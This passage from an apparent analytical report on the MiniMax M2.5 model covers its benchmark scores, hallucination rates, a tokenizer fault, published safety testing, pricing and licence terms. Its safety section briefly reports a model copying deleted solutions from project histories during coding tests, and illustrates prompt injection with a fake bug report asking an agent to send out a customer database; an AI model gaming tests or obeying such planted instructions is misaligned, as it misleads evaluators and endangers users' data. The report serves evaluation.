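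Tasks average about four requirements, and the tested model passes only if it meets all of them. A language model grades each requirement without seeing the trajectory, partly to reduce the risk of favoritism. This grader agreed with human labels 98.5% of the time, compared with 66% for GDPval's automatic grader, probably because it is much easier to judge whether a ratio is correct than whether one report is better than another.

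Hugging Face lists M2.5's score as 6.2%, or about 30 of the 480 tasks. In the original paper, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0%, GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4%. The two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 4.7% and 4.0%.

M2.5 would probably still score low with partial credit. GPT-OSS-120B met 14.5% of the requirements on an average task, and Opus 4.5 met 34.8%. If M2.5 followed the same pattern, it met roughly a sixth of them.

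These comparisons are approximate. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, warns that scores on this benchmark depend on the scaffold, the reasoning setting and the software version. Such differences could easily change M2.5's rank among the open-weight models, but they are less likely to explain why GPT-5.2 scored almost four times as high.

To score this low, M2.5 must often have missed a file, misread the material or made a mistake in the analysis. Poor slide design or formatting can't account for most of the failures, because 422 of the 480 tasks only require the model to reply with a message.

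### Spreadsheets and financial models

MiniMax's own later tests show a similar gap. MEWC v2 consists of 100 hard problems from the Microsoft Excel World Championship. Finance Modeling Pro covers building financial models in Excel, which MiniMax scores against experts' criteria. MM Claw is an internal test of office tasks.

| Test | M2.5 | M2.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
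| MM Claw | 57.6 | 62.7 | 75.4 | 61.8 |
| MEWC v2 | 49.8 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 42.2 |
| Finance Modeling Pro | 33.8 | 57.0 | 69.0 | 35.6 |

At launch, MiniMax named Excel financial modeling as one of M2.5's strengths, but in the company's later test M2.5 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6. MiniMax published these figures to promote M2.7, so it had a reason to choose tests on which M2.5 looked weak. Still, the results agree with those of the outside testers.

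M2.5 beat one closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MEWC v2 and nearly matched it on Finance Modeling Pro. M2.7 has the same number of parameters but scored 23.2 points higher than M2.5 on the finance test, which suggests that M2.5's weakness there came mainly from its training.

MiniMax Agent, the company's own product, may produce better documents than these tests suggest. It adds "Office Skills", prepared instructions for Word, PowerPoint and Excel that it loads according to the file type. Users had also built more than 10,000 "Experts", reusable set-ups for particular kinds of work. MiniMax hasn't published a test of how much either feature improves the results.

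### M2.5 at work inside MiniMax

At launch, MiniMax said M2.5 "autonomously" completed 30% of the company's own tasks, in departments from research to finance, and generated 80% of the new code saved to its repositories.

The share of tasks may say little about the time saved. Suppose a team has ten tasks, and M2.5 completes three that would each take a person five minutes, while people do seven that each take four hours. M2.5 has then completed 30% of the tasks but saved less than 1% of the working time. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know:

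- what MiniMax counts as a task, and how long each would take a person
- whether "autonomously" rules out corrections and repeated attempts
- who decided that a task was complete, and how often someone had to redo it later
- which weeks and departments the figure covers

The code figure is easier to define because a repository records every change. But M2.5 could write 80% of the lines while programmers decide what to build, reject most of its attempts and fix the rest. Tests and routine configuration files can also add many lines with little effort. A useful check would be to take a random sample of changes, record how much people edited them and see how much of the code was still in use a few months later.

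Both figures may be accurate, and neither contradicts the low score on APEX-Agents, since a company can give a model its simpler tasks and keep the harder ones for people. But MiniMax was using its own model for the kinds of jobs it had trained the model to do, so another firm would probably see a lower share at first.

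## Reasoning, factual errors and safety testing

M2.5 trailed the leading closed models on most tests of reasoning and knowledge, and it usually answered factual questions even when it lacked the information. MiniMax published no safety tests with the model, and few outside safety studies cover M2.5 specifically.

### Six general tests

The model's Hugging Face page gives its results on six tests that involve no agent work. MiniMax ran the tests itself, following the methods of Artificial Analysis.

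| Test | M2.1 | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.0 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 22.2 | 19.4 | 30.7 | 37.2 | 31.4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.0 | 44.4 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 70.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
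| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |

M2.5 nearly matched the closed models on long texts and beat Opus 4.6 by 17 points at following instructions. M2.5's gap on AIME25 comes to about three or four problems, since the test has only 30. The model was relatively weakest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields, where it scored about half as high as Gemini 3 Pro.

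That is also the only one of the six tests where M2.5 did worse than M2.1. The drop of 2.8 points is more than chance would usually produce on a test of this size. Training on agent tasks may have reduced the model's general knowledge, even though MiniMax mixed in other subjects to prevent this.

The other evidence suggests that M2.5 didn't lose much factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's separate test of factual recall, M2.5 answered 25% of questions correctly, up from 22% for M2.1. M2.7, which has the same network, got about 26%, yet Artificial Analysis found that it scored 9 points higher than M2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. M2.7 also wrote 55% more text across the firm's tests. Longer reasoning may therefore explain much of M2.7's recovery, and M2.5 may have lost points because it reasoned less well on hard questions, not because it had lost knowledge.

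Sources disagree on M2.5's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives 85.2, which would mean M2.7 lost 3.4 points. Hugging Face lists 80.1, which would mean M2.7 gained 1.7. The 85.2 could be a copying error, because it is identical to M2.5's GPQA-Diamond score. Until MiniMax clears this up, MMLU-Pro is poor evidence that either model lost knowledge.

### The Intelligence Index

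In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index consisted of ten tests: the six above, MMLU-Pro, and one each for programming, command-line use and simulated customer service. By the time M2.5 came out, the firm had added GDPval-AA, its test of office work.

M2.5 scored 42 at launch, level with GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 among open-weight models and behind Kimi K2.5 (47) and GLM-5 (50). In the firm's review, it scored 56 on the agent tests alone, up from 47 for M2.1. The overall score rose by only two points, so scores on the rest of the index can hardly have improved.

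M2.7 scored 50 in March without any increase in size, so M2.5's smaller size doesn't fully explain why it scored lower than GLM-5. Artificial Analysis attributed M2.7's improvement to better agent work and fewer invented facts.

M2.5's score of 42 is useful only for comparing it with models from the same period. Artificial Analysis has revised the index since then, so a model that scores 42 in late 2026 may be better or worse than M2.5. In November 2026, for example, the firm gave a score of 20 to Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model from Thinking Machines, but that doesn't mean it is half as capable as M2.5. The firm now lists M2.5 as deprecated and suggests M2.7 instead.

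### Guessing and abstaining

A model **hallucinates** when it states something false as fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis measures this. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model can't search or use other tools, and it is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

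The firm reports three figures:

- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions not answered correctly
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) / all questions

Suppose two models each answer three questions out of ten correctly. One gives wrong answers to most of the remaining seven, while the second more often declines to answer.

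| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent guesser | 3 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 6/7 = 86% | −30 |
| More cautious model | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30% | 2/7 = 29% | +10 |

The two models would get the same score on an ordinary test, where any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. On the Omniscience Index, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half.

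Artificial Analysis' figures for the MiniMax models convert into approximate results per hundred questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partially correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2.1 | 22 | 52 | 26 | 67% | −30 |
| M2.5 | 25 | 66 | 9 | 88% | −41 |
| M2.7 | 26 | 25 | 49 | 34% | +1 |

The firm's March figures for M2.5 differ slightly, with an index of −40 and a hallucination rate of about 89%. Either way, M2.5 gave three more correct answers per hundred than M2.1 but fourteen more incorrect ones, which is a bad tradeoff for anyone who can't easily check the answers.

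About 66% of all of M2.5's responses were incorrect, so the 88% figure isn't the share of its answers that were false. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that leading models find hard, so the rate on everyday questions should be much lower.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing to answer anything would score 0 on the index. This would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested, far above M2.5. Such a model would be useless, so the index is best read together with accuracy.

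M2.5 can look facts up when it runs as an agent, which should prevent many of these errors, but it has to recognize when it needs to. If it is unsure of a function's name in the online shop's payment library, it may write a plausible name instead of opening the documentation. The shop's tests would probably catch that mistake. A legal memo has no such tests, so an invented court case could easily reach the client.

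M2.7 shows that a network of this size can be much more cautious. Its hallucination rate was lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%, and Artificial Analysis attributes the whole improvement over M2.5 to the model declining to answer more often. MiniMax hasn't explained why M2.5 is less cautious than M2.1. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning often gives an honest "I don't know" no more reward than a wrong answer, so the model loses no reward by guessing.

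### The singer's missing name

Users in China discovered that M2-series models could identify the singer Ma Jiaqi's band and when he debuted, but often couldn't write his name. MiniMax published an explanation on WeChat on 9 May 2026, according to Taibo's *MiniMax responds with a lengthy article* (2026). The company added the explanation to its website on 26 May.

The models' vocabulary treats the two Chinese characters of "Jiaqi" as a single token. MiniMax first suspected that the model had never learned this token properly. To check, its researchers gave the model two questions and answers about other pop groups, then asked who led Ma's band, Teens in Times. The model wrote his name correctly before fine-tuning but avoided it afterwards. It had therefore lost the ability in later training, where fewer than five examples contained the token.

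The fault affected writing but not reading because the network uses separate output and input tables. The entry for "Jiaqi" had hardly changed in the input table but had shifted a great deal in the output table. This fits how such training updates the two tables. An input entry gets a direct correction only when its token appears in the text, but at every position, training raises the output score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. A token that is almost never the correct one therefore gets many small updates that make the model less likely to write it.

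MiniMax measured the shift with **cosine similarity**, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed. After ordinary fine-tuning, 9,805 output entries, or 4.9% of the vocabulary, had fallen below 0.95. Japanese was by far the worst affected, with 29.7% of its tokens below that level, compared with 3.9% for Chinese.

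This helped explain an older complaint that M2.5 sometimes mixed other languages into its Japanese. MiniMax asked a model with ordinary fine-tuning a question in Japanese about when people give New Year's money. Of 100 answers, 47 contained Russian characters.

To repair the model, MiniMax shuffled the vocabulary, cut it into lists of about 8,000 tokens and trained the model to repeat each list. About 25 lists cover the vocabulary once, so 500 such conversations gave the model at least 20 chances to write every token. Afterwards, Russian characters appeared in only 1 of 100 answers to the same question, and no output entry was below 0.97. The model also passed 13 of 16 checks on particular names and words, up from 4 before the repair. Chinese characters in Korean answers fell only from 49% to 38%, which MiniMax thinks may be due to mixed-language training data.

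These results strongly support MiniMax's explanation, at least for Japanese. But the company reports no coding or reasoning scores for the repaired model, so it's unclear whether the extra training had side effects. MiniMax says it fixed the problem in later updates, which don't change copies of M2.5 that people have already downloaded.

Political censorship is unlikely to be why M2.5, a Chinese model, can't write certain names, because it also failed to repeat ordinary words such as "land tax", and practice at repeating tokens fixed these failures. One of the other missing names, Wang Dan, may raise suspicion because it sounds like that of a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but MiniMax's example has a different second character. These findings don't show how M2.5 handles political questions.

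### What MiniMax published about safety

The M2.5 model card reports no safety tests, whether for harmful requests, attempts to get around the model's refusals, or dangerous behaviour by agents. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports none in its evaluation section either, and MiniMax's list of research posts from October 2025 to August 2026 includes no safety report.

MiniMax may well have tested the model privately, but customers have no results to examine. The system prompt MiniMax recommends offers little protection, since it includes only the model's name, its developer and a statement that it is a helpful assistant. Any refusals must therefore come from the model's training or from added filters. NVIDIA, which hosts M2.5, tells customers to test the model further with data from their own use before they deploy it.

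The lack of published tests matters more as the models become better at technical work. In its May report, MiniMax said it was expanding a system called CVE-Factory to support autonomous cybersecurity research, including analysis of software vulnerabilities. An agent that is good at finding vulnerabilities can help defenders, but it may also help attackers. The report includes no test of how the models respond to someone who wants to break into a system. MiniMax has since said it will evaluate M4's safety before releasing the weights, which would be an improvement if it also publishes the results.

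### Independent tests of M2.5

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, reports the most detailed public result for M2.5 specifically. The test tries to lead a model towards a harmful response over several turns of conversation, and refines its attempts over several rounds. M2.5 refused 3.0% of the time, the lowest rate among eight models, and the attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time.

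M2.5's result wasn't unusual. The attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against both Gemini 2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Haiku refused in 85.9% of cases. M2.5's low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that it was more dangerous than the others. Its slightly better result isn't clear evidence of sound judgment either, because it scored lowest on understanding the client's situation, at 0.811 against an average of 0.958. The safest conclusion is that M2.5 is unsuitable for unsupervised counselling, as the other models seem to be.

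Cisco includes M2, M2.1 and M2.5 in its AI Defense leaderboard. The security company Holistic AI tested M2 for harmful responses and resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. M2's results may not apply to M2.5, since further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its architecture. For example, the hallucination rate fell from 89% in M2 to 67% in M2.1, then rose to 88% in M2.5.

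A more relevant danger for a coding agent is **prompt injection**, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A fake bug report to the online shop might end with a request to send the customer database to an outside address. A safe agent would treat the request as part of the report and not follow it. There seems to be no detailed public study of how often such attacks succeed against M2.5.

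There seems to be no test of whether M2.5 deceives its users, evades oversight or exceeds its permissions. The closest evidence comes from coding tests, where it copied deleted solutions from project histories and once pushed code to the wrong branch. Neither case shows an intention to deceive or provides a rate that a customer could use to estimate the risk.

### Political censorship

China requires providers of generative AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Two substantial studies from 2026 tested how Chinese models handle political requests, but neither included a MiniMax model.

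In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused more often when a request involved organizing people, even in support of the government.

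*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests based on uncontroversial facts but only 18% of those critical of China. The corresponding rates were 88% and 24% for Kimi K3, and 99% and 92% for GLM 5.2. These Chinese models differ so much that M2.5's origin isn't enough to predict how it would respond.

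A model's answers can also depend on how people access it. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer them. If MiniMax uses a similar filter, M2.5 could respond differently through the company's paid service than on a customer's own machine, so a test for censorship would need to cover both.

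## Price and speed

M2.5 was very cheap for a model of its ability in February 2026, but MiniMax's price claims are easy to misread. The faster version cost more, and the advertised hourly price mostly covers the text the model writes. In agent work, customers can pay more for the text it reads than for the text it writes.

### What "half that" meant

MiniMax launched two versions, which it said were equally capable. M2.5-Lightning produced about 100 tokens per second and cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens. Standard M2.5 produced about 50 tokens per second and, according to the company, cost half as much.

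Read literally, this means the standard price is $0.15 for input and $1.20 for output. The AI Track's *MiniMax Releases M2.5 AI Models Promising Near Frontier Performance* reported those prices, but Artificial Analysis lists the model at $0.30 and $1.20. The software company Atoms attributed the difference on its blog to resellers setting their own prices.

MiniMax's own price lists suggest a simpler explanation, that only the standard version's output price was half that of the fast version. In an older list, both versions of M2.1 cost $0.30 for input, and the fast one cost twice as much for output. In a later list in yuan, both versions of M2.5 cost 2.1 yuan for input, while output costs 8.4 yuan for the standard version and 16.8 yuan for the fast one. Price Per Token (2026), a site that tracks model prices, also listed the standard version at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output two days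 after the launch.

MiniMax has since renamed the fast version "highspeed" and doubled its input price. MiniMax's *Pay as You Go* now lists it at $0.60 for input and $2.40 for output. The standard version now costs half as much for both, but only because the fast version's input price rose. The calculations below use the launch prices, when input cost $0.30 for both versions.

### A dollar an hour

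The output alone comes to slightly less than the advertised $1 an hour at 100 tokens per second and $0.30 at 50:

- Lightning: 100 × 3,600 = 360,000 tokens, which cost $0.86 at $2.40 per million
- Standard: 50 × 3,600 = 180,000 tokens, which cost $0.22 at $1.20 per million

MiniMax doesn't explain the difference. It may have rounded up or allowed for a small amount of input. The extra $0.14 in Lightning's hourly cost would buy about 450,000 input tokens at the full price.

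The company also said that $10,000 would keep four instances running for a year. This is roughly right for the standard version. Four instances run for a total of 35,040 hours a year, which costs $10,512 at $0.30 an hour, or about $7,600 counting only output. Four Lightning instances would cost about $35,000 at MiniMax's own rate of $1 an hour.

These sums describe a model that writes without stopping and reads almost nothing. An agent does the opposite.

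### The cost of one repair

MiniMax reported that M2.5 averaged 3.52 million tokens and 22.8 minutes per task on SWE-bench Verified. At 100 tokens per second, the model could generate at most 136,800 tokens in that time in a single stream. At least 3.38 million tokens, about 96% of the total, must therefore have been input, mostly history sent again with each request.

At the full input price, that history costs $1.01, three times as much as the output. With **prompt caching**, the service stores its calculations for text it has already processed and charges less when the same text is sent again. For M2.5, cached input costs $0.03 per million tokens, a tenth of the full price.

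The saving depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. A billing example in MiniMax's *Prompt Caching* assumes 90%, but the share could be higher in a long repair. If the history grows evenly to 100,000 tokens over 70 steps, the model reads about 3.5 million tokens in total. Only 100,000 of those are new, so about 97% could come from the cache.

The table uses the more cautious figure of 90% and the highest possible output. For the hourly figures, it assumes that the standard version takes twice as long, or 45.6 minutes.

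| | Lightning | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $0.33 | $0.16 |
| Input without caching | $1.01 | $1.01 |
| Input with 90% cached | $0.19 | $0.19 |
| **Task without caching** | **$1.34** | **$1.18** |
| **Task with 90% cached** | **$0.52** | **$0.36** |
| Hour without caching | $3.53 | $1.55 |
| Hour with 90% cached | $1.37 | $0.47 |

Without caching, an hour of repairs costs three and a half times the advertised $1 on Lightning and five times the advertised $0.30 on the standard version. Running four standard instances for a year would cost about $54,000 without caching or about $16,500 with it, instead of $10,000.

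The actual output is probably well below the maximum, because the agent spends some of its 22.8 minutes waiting for tests and other tools. If it waits half the time, an hour on Lightning with caching costs about $0.95. So $1 an hour is a reasonable estimate for a coding agent if caching works well.

### When caching fails

Caching only works for text that is identical to an earlier request from the beginning. The service compares the tool descriptions first, then the standing instructions and then the messages. If something changes, everything after it counts as new.

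This makes it expensive to remove old context. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop has 100,000 tokens of cached history, and the scaffold deletes a 10,000-token search result from near the start. Reading the full history on the next request would have cost $0.003. Reading the remaining 90,000 tokens costs $0.027, because nearly all of them no longer match the cache. Each later step saves only $0.0003, so it takes about 80 steps to recover the extra cost. Deletion is therefore a poor way to save money, though it may still be worthwhile if the model works better with a shorter history.

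Cached text also expires. MiniMax's automatic cache keeps text for a period that depends on how busy the service is. A second cache, which developers control, keeps text for five minutes after its last use. If the shop's tests run for six minutes, the shop may have to pay full price for the whole history on the next request.

Storing text in the developer-controlled cache also costs $0.375 per million tokens, 25% more than ordinary input. This saves money if the model reads the text again even once, because the second reading costs 90% less. The automatic cache has no storage charge.

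### A tenth to a twentieth of whose price?

MiniMax said that, based on output prices, M2.5 cost a tenth to a twentieth as much as "Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5". In February 2026, the standard list prices per million tokens for the models it was competing with were:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $0.175 | $14.00 |
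| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 |

The next table shows these models' costs as multiples of the cost of each version of M2.5. The last two columns compare the cost of the whole repair, excluding any charges for storing text. They assume that every model uses the same number of tokens and gets 90% of its input from the cache.

| Model | Output, standard | Output, Lightning | Repair, standard | Repair, Lightning |
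|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 5.6 |

The claim is accurate for the standard version's output price, though the multiple falls to 8.3 if MiniMax meant the original GPT-5, which cost $10. For Lightning, the claim is accurate only in comparison with Opus.

M2.5's price advantage over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is smaller when input is included, because those models' input costs only six or seven times as much as M2.5's. A customer moving a coding agent from either of them to Lightning could expect to pay about a sixth as much, rather than a tenth, if the number of tokens stayed the same.

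### What a finished task costs

MiniMax said that a SWE-bench Verified task cost 10% as much with M2.5 as with Opus 4.6, but it gave no dollar amounts and didn't say which version it had priced or whether it had counted caching. (For its office benchmark, GDPval-MM, it left caching out.)

If both models had used the same number of tokens, M2.5 would have cost 5% to 8% as much as Opus, depending on the version and the caching. MiniMax's figure is 10%, which suggests that Opus finished its tasks with about half to four fifths as many tokens as M2.5. Opus would then be somewhat less expensive to use, relative to M2.5, than its price per token implies.

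The AI Track reports that MiniMax claims a typical task costs about $0.15, compared with $3.00 for Opus 4.6. That would be 5% of the Opus cost, rather than the 10% in MiniMax's announcement. A SWE-bench repair could cost as little as $0.15 on the standard version only if nearly all the input came from the cache and the model wrote about 40,000 tokens. The figure may refer to shorter tasks.

OpenHands's review of MiniMax M2.5 found the model about 13 times cheaper than Opus across five kinds of software work. This is the best outside support for MiniMax's claim because it comes from running both models on the same tasks. However, M2.5 copied deleted code on one of the five tests, which may have made its runs there shorter and cheaper.

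Failed attempts also cost money. M2.5 and Opus succeed about equally often on SWE-bench Verified, so counting failures barely changes the cost comparison there. On the newer problems in SWE-rebench's February round, M2.5 solved 54.6% and Opus solved 65.3%. At those rates, if an attempt with M2.5 costs 10% as much as one with Opus, each solved problem costs about 12% as much.

The time people spend checking the work matters more. Suppose an attempt costs $0.52 with M2.5 and $5.20 with Opus, and a programmer has to review every attempt. At February's success rates, M2.5 is cheaper per success if each review costs less than about $23, or 23 minutes of work at $60 an hour. Above that, Opus is cheaper because fewer of its attempts fail, so programmers spend less time reviewing failures. M2.5 therefore offers the best value where tests can reject bad attempts automatically.

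Artificial Analysis measures cost differently, by adding up what it pays to run its whole Intelligence Index. It published no figure for Opus 4.6 alongside these, but Artificial Analysis did compare M2.5 with other cheap models in March 2026:

| Model | Index score | Output tokens | Cost of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42 | 56 million | $125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50 | 87 million | $176 |
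| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 89 million | $371 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 110 million | $547 |

M2.5 cost about a third as much as Kimi K2.5 and less than a quarter as much as GLM-5, though both scored higher. It cost less than half the $278 for Google's small Gemini 3 Flash. Part of the saving came from generating fewer output tokens. Artificial Analysis noted in its launch review that GLM-4.7 had needed about 167 million output tokens to match M2.5's score of 42.

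M2.7 has the same token prices as M2.5 but cost 41% more to run on the index because it wrote more. The extra cost was probably worth it, given M2.7's much higher score. M2.5's 56 million output tokens cost about $67 at $1.20 per million, so nearly half of its $125 bill was for input, even though the index includes many short questions.

### The 37% speedup

MiniMax said that M2.5 completed SWE-bench Verified 37% faster than M2.1. The average time fell from 31.3 minutes to 22.8. There are two ways to express this:

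- Increase in speed: 31.3/22.8 − 1 = 37%
- Reduction in time: (31.3 − 22.8)/31.3 = 27%

M2.5 is 37% faster than M2.1, which shortens the wait by about 27%. A task that took M2.1 an hour would take M2.5 about 44 minutes.

M2.5 used only 5% fewer tokens than M2.1 (3.52 million, down from 3.72 million), so this wasn't the main reason it was faster. MiniMax credits improvements such as running tools in parallel, which training encouraged with a bonus for finishing sooner. Faster serving could also have contributed, but MiniMax doesn't say how many tokens per second M2.1 produced in the comparison.

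M2.5's average time was almost identical to the 22.9 minutes MiniMax measured for Claude Opus 4.6. But MiniMax also said that M2.5 was served at nearly twice the speed of other frontier models. If so, M2.5 needed its faster output to match Opus's time, either because it wrote more or because it spent longer waiting for tools. The cost figures also suggest that Opus used fewer tokens.

The standard version would probably have been slower than Opus. If M2.5 spent half of the 22.8 minutes writing, halving its output speed would add 11.4 minutes, for a total of 34.2. MiniMax's launch claims about speed and price therefore describe different versions of the model. A customer could get Opus's run time with Lightning, or output at a tenth to a twentieth of competitors' prices with standard M2.5.

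Lightning's higher price reflects the higher cost of generating tokens faster. A server produces tokens most cheaply when many users share it, but each user then receives them more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* estimates the cost of running these models on NVIDIA's H200 processors at $0.10 per million tokens when each user gets 34 tokens per second, $0.14 at 56 and $0.20 at 78. These estimates count input and output together, for requests with about eight times as much input as output.

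M2.5 can also be slow to start its answer, even when its output is fast, because it reasons first. Shortly after the launch, Price Per Token measured an output speed of 80 tokens per second and a median wait of 1.5 seconds for the first token. But across the companies that serve the model, Artificial Analysis found a median wait of 21 seconds for the first token of the actual answer, compared with 18 for similar open-weight models. This wait hardly matters for a long repair, but it would be annoying in a customer-service chat.

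### Cheap models in late 2026

M2.5's price hasn't changed since launch, but by the end of 2026 it is no longer especially low. The table lists prices per million tokens. The last column compares the cost of the same SWE-bench repair at those prices, with 90% of the input cached and standard M2.5 set to 100.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, standard | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | 100 |
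| MiniMax M3 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 | 126 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | ¥2 | ¥0.04 | ¥8 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, other hours | ¥1 | ¥0.02 | ¥4 | 38 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | 50 |
| Meta Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | 32 |
| MiniMax M4 | $0.80 | $0.05 | $3.10 | 237 |

The table compares M2.5's price in yuan with DeepSeek's prices for the version of 17 October 2026. The DeepSeek prices come from 智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site.

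MiniMax itself undercut M2.5 with M3.1 Flash two days after that DeepSeek release. M3.1 Flash costs exactly half as much as standard M2.5 for input, cached input and output, and its median speed is above 170 tokens per second, so customers can now get a low price and high speed in the same model. The much larger M3 now has the same input and output prices as M2.5 after what MiniMax calls a permanent 50% discount, but its cached input costs twice as much.

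Cached input has fallen the most in price. Muse Ember's cached input costs less than a seventh as much as M2.5's, while its output costs a little under half as much. This helps coding agents most, because much of their budget goes to rereading their own history.

The repair column assumes that every model uses as many tokens as M2.5 did, which is unlikely and can be far off. In Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 have the same input and output prices and the same score on the current Intelligence Index, but at maximum effort Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task and Haiku costs $0.41. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores slightly lower and costs $0.60.

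With M4, MiniMax no longer competes on low price alone. It charges more than two and a half times as much for M4's input and output as for M2.5's. Artificial Analysis puts the cost of running M4 at $1.74 per index task, about twelve times the cost of running Muse Ember. M4 scores 47 and Muse Ember scores 36.

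## The weights, the licence and running the model independently

Customers can download M2.5's weights and run the model on their own machines, or pay a company other than MiniMax to run it for them. The licence allows commercial use on easier terms than MiniMax later set for M2.7 and M3. The main obstacles are the memory the model needs and the quality it loses when compressed to use less.

### What MiniMax released

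MiniMax published the weights at 8 bits per parameter, along with the configuration file, recommended settings, a tool-calling guide, and deployment guides for several serving programs. It didn't publish the text, tasks, environments or code used to train the model.

The European Open Source AI Index records which parts of a model its developer has made public. Its April 2026 entry for MiniMax M2.5 lists the weights as available, but not the training data, a datasheet describing that data, or the training code. It also lists no technical paper, but one was published in May.

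This is the difference between open weights and open source in the fuller sense. With the weights, the online shop's programmers can run M2.5, study it and train it further on their own code. They would need the parts that MiniMax did not release to rebuild the model without a data source they distrust, or to check whether its training data included SWE-bench's answers.

The index does credit MiniMax with releasing the base model, the version before fine-tuning, but this looks like a mistake. The entry lists MiniMax-Text-01, with a question mark, which is an older model about twice the size of M2.5, so M2.5 can't be a further-trained version of it.

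### MIT, modified MIT and a second licence

M2.5's Hugging Face page lists its licence as "modified-mit", but some reports, such as *MiniMax Releases M2.5 Model* (2026), say it has the MIT licence. The MIT licence lets people use, change and sell software if they keep the copyright notice. The confusion may go back to M2, whose page listed "mit" until rogeryoungh corrected the label in *Update LICENSE*.

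The modification adds one sentence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax MIT Variant 2025* reproduces from a draft for M2.7. The sentence requires anyone who uses the software, or something derived from it, for a commercial product or service to "prominently display" the model's name on the user interface. For M2.5, *MiniMax-M2.5 Released* (2026) gives that name as "MiniMax M2.5".

The condition applies to businesses of any size or revenue, but not to hobbyists or academic researchers, and it involves no fee. If M2.5 answers questions in the shop's chat window, the shop has to show the name there. It is less clear whether the shop has to show the name if it only uses M2.5 to fix its code, because "used for" a commercial product could include building one.

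The GitHub repository also contains a second document, the MiniMax Model License, dated 13 February 2026. It too allows commercial use without payment, and it has no display rule, but it adds other conditions:

- Anyone who offers a product or service that uses the model must supply a copy of the agreement.
- Users may not support any military purpose, or let the model make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights.
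- Users lose the licence if they sue anyone on the grounds that the model or its output infringes their intellectual property.
- If MiniMax ends the licence because of a breach, the user must delete the model. Disputes go to arbitration in Singapore.

It is unclear which document governs the weights. In the draft for M2.7, MiniMax put the modified MIT text in a file called LICENSE-CODE, which suggests one licence for the code and another for the model. But M2.5's Hugging Face page, where most people get the weights, links only to the modified MIT licence. The two texts differ on what a defence contractor may do, so a cautious company would follow both.

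M2.5 isn't open source in the usual legal sense under either document. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, hasn't approved the modified MIT licence, and its definition doesn't allow licences to ban particular fields of use.

### Stricter terms for M2.7, easier ones for M3

ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* gives the terms for M2.7, and MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M3 gives those for M3.

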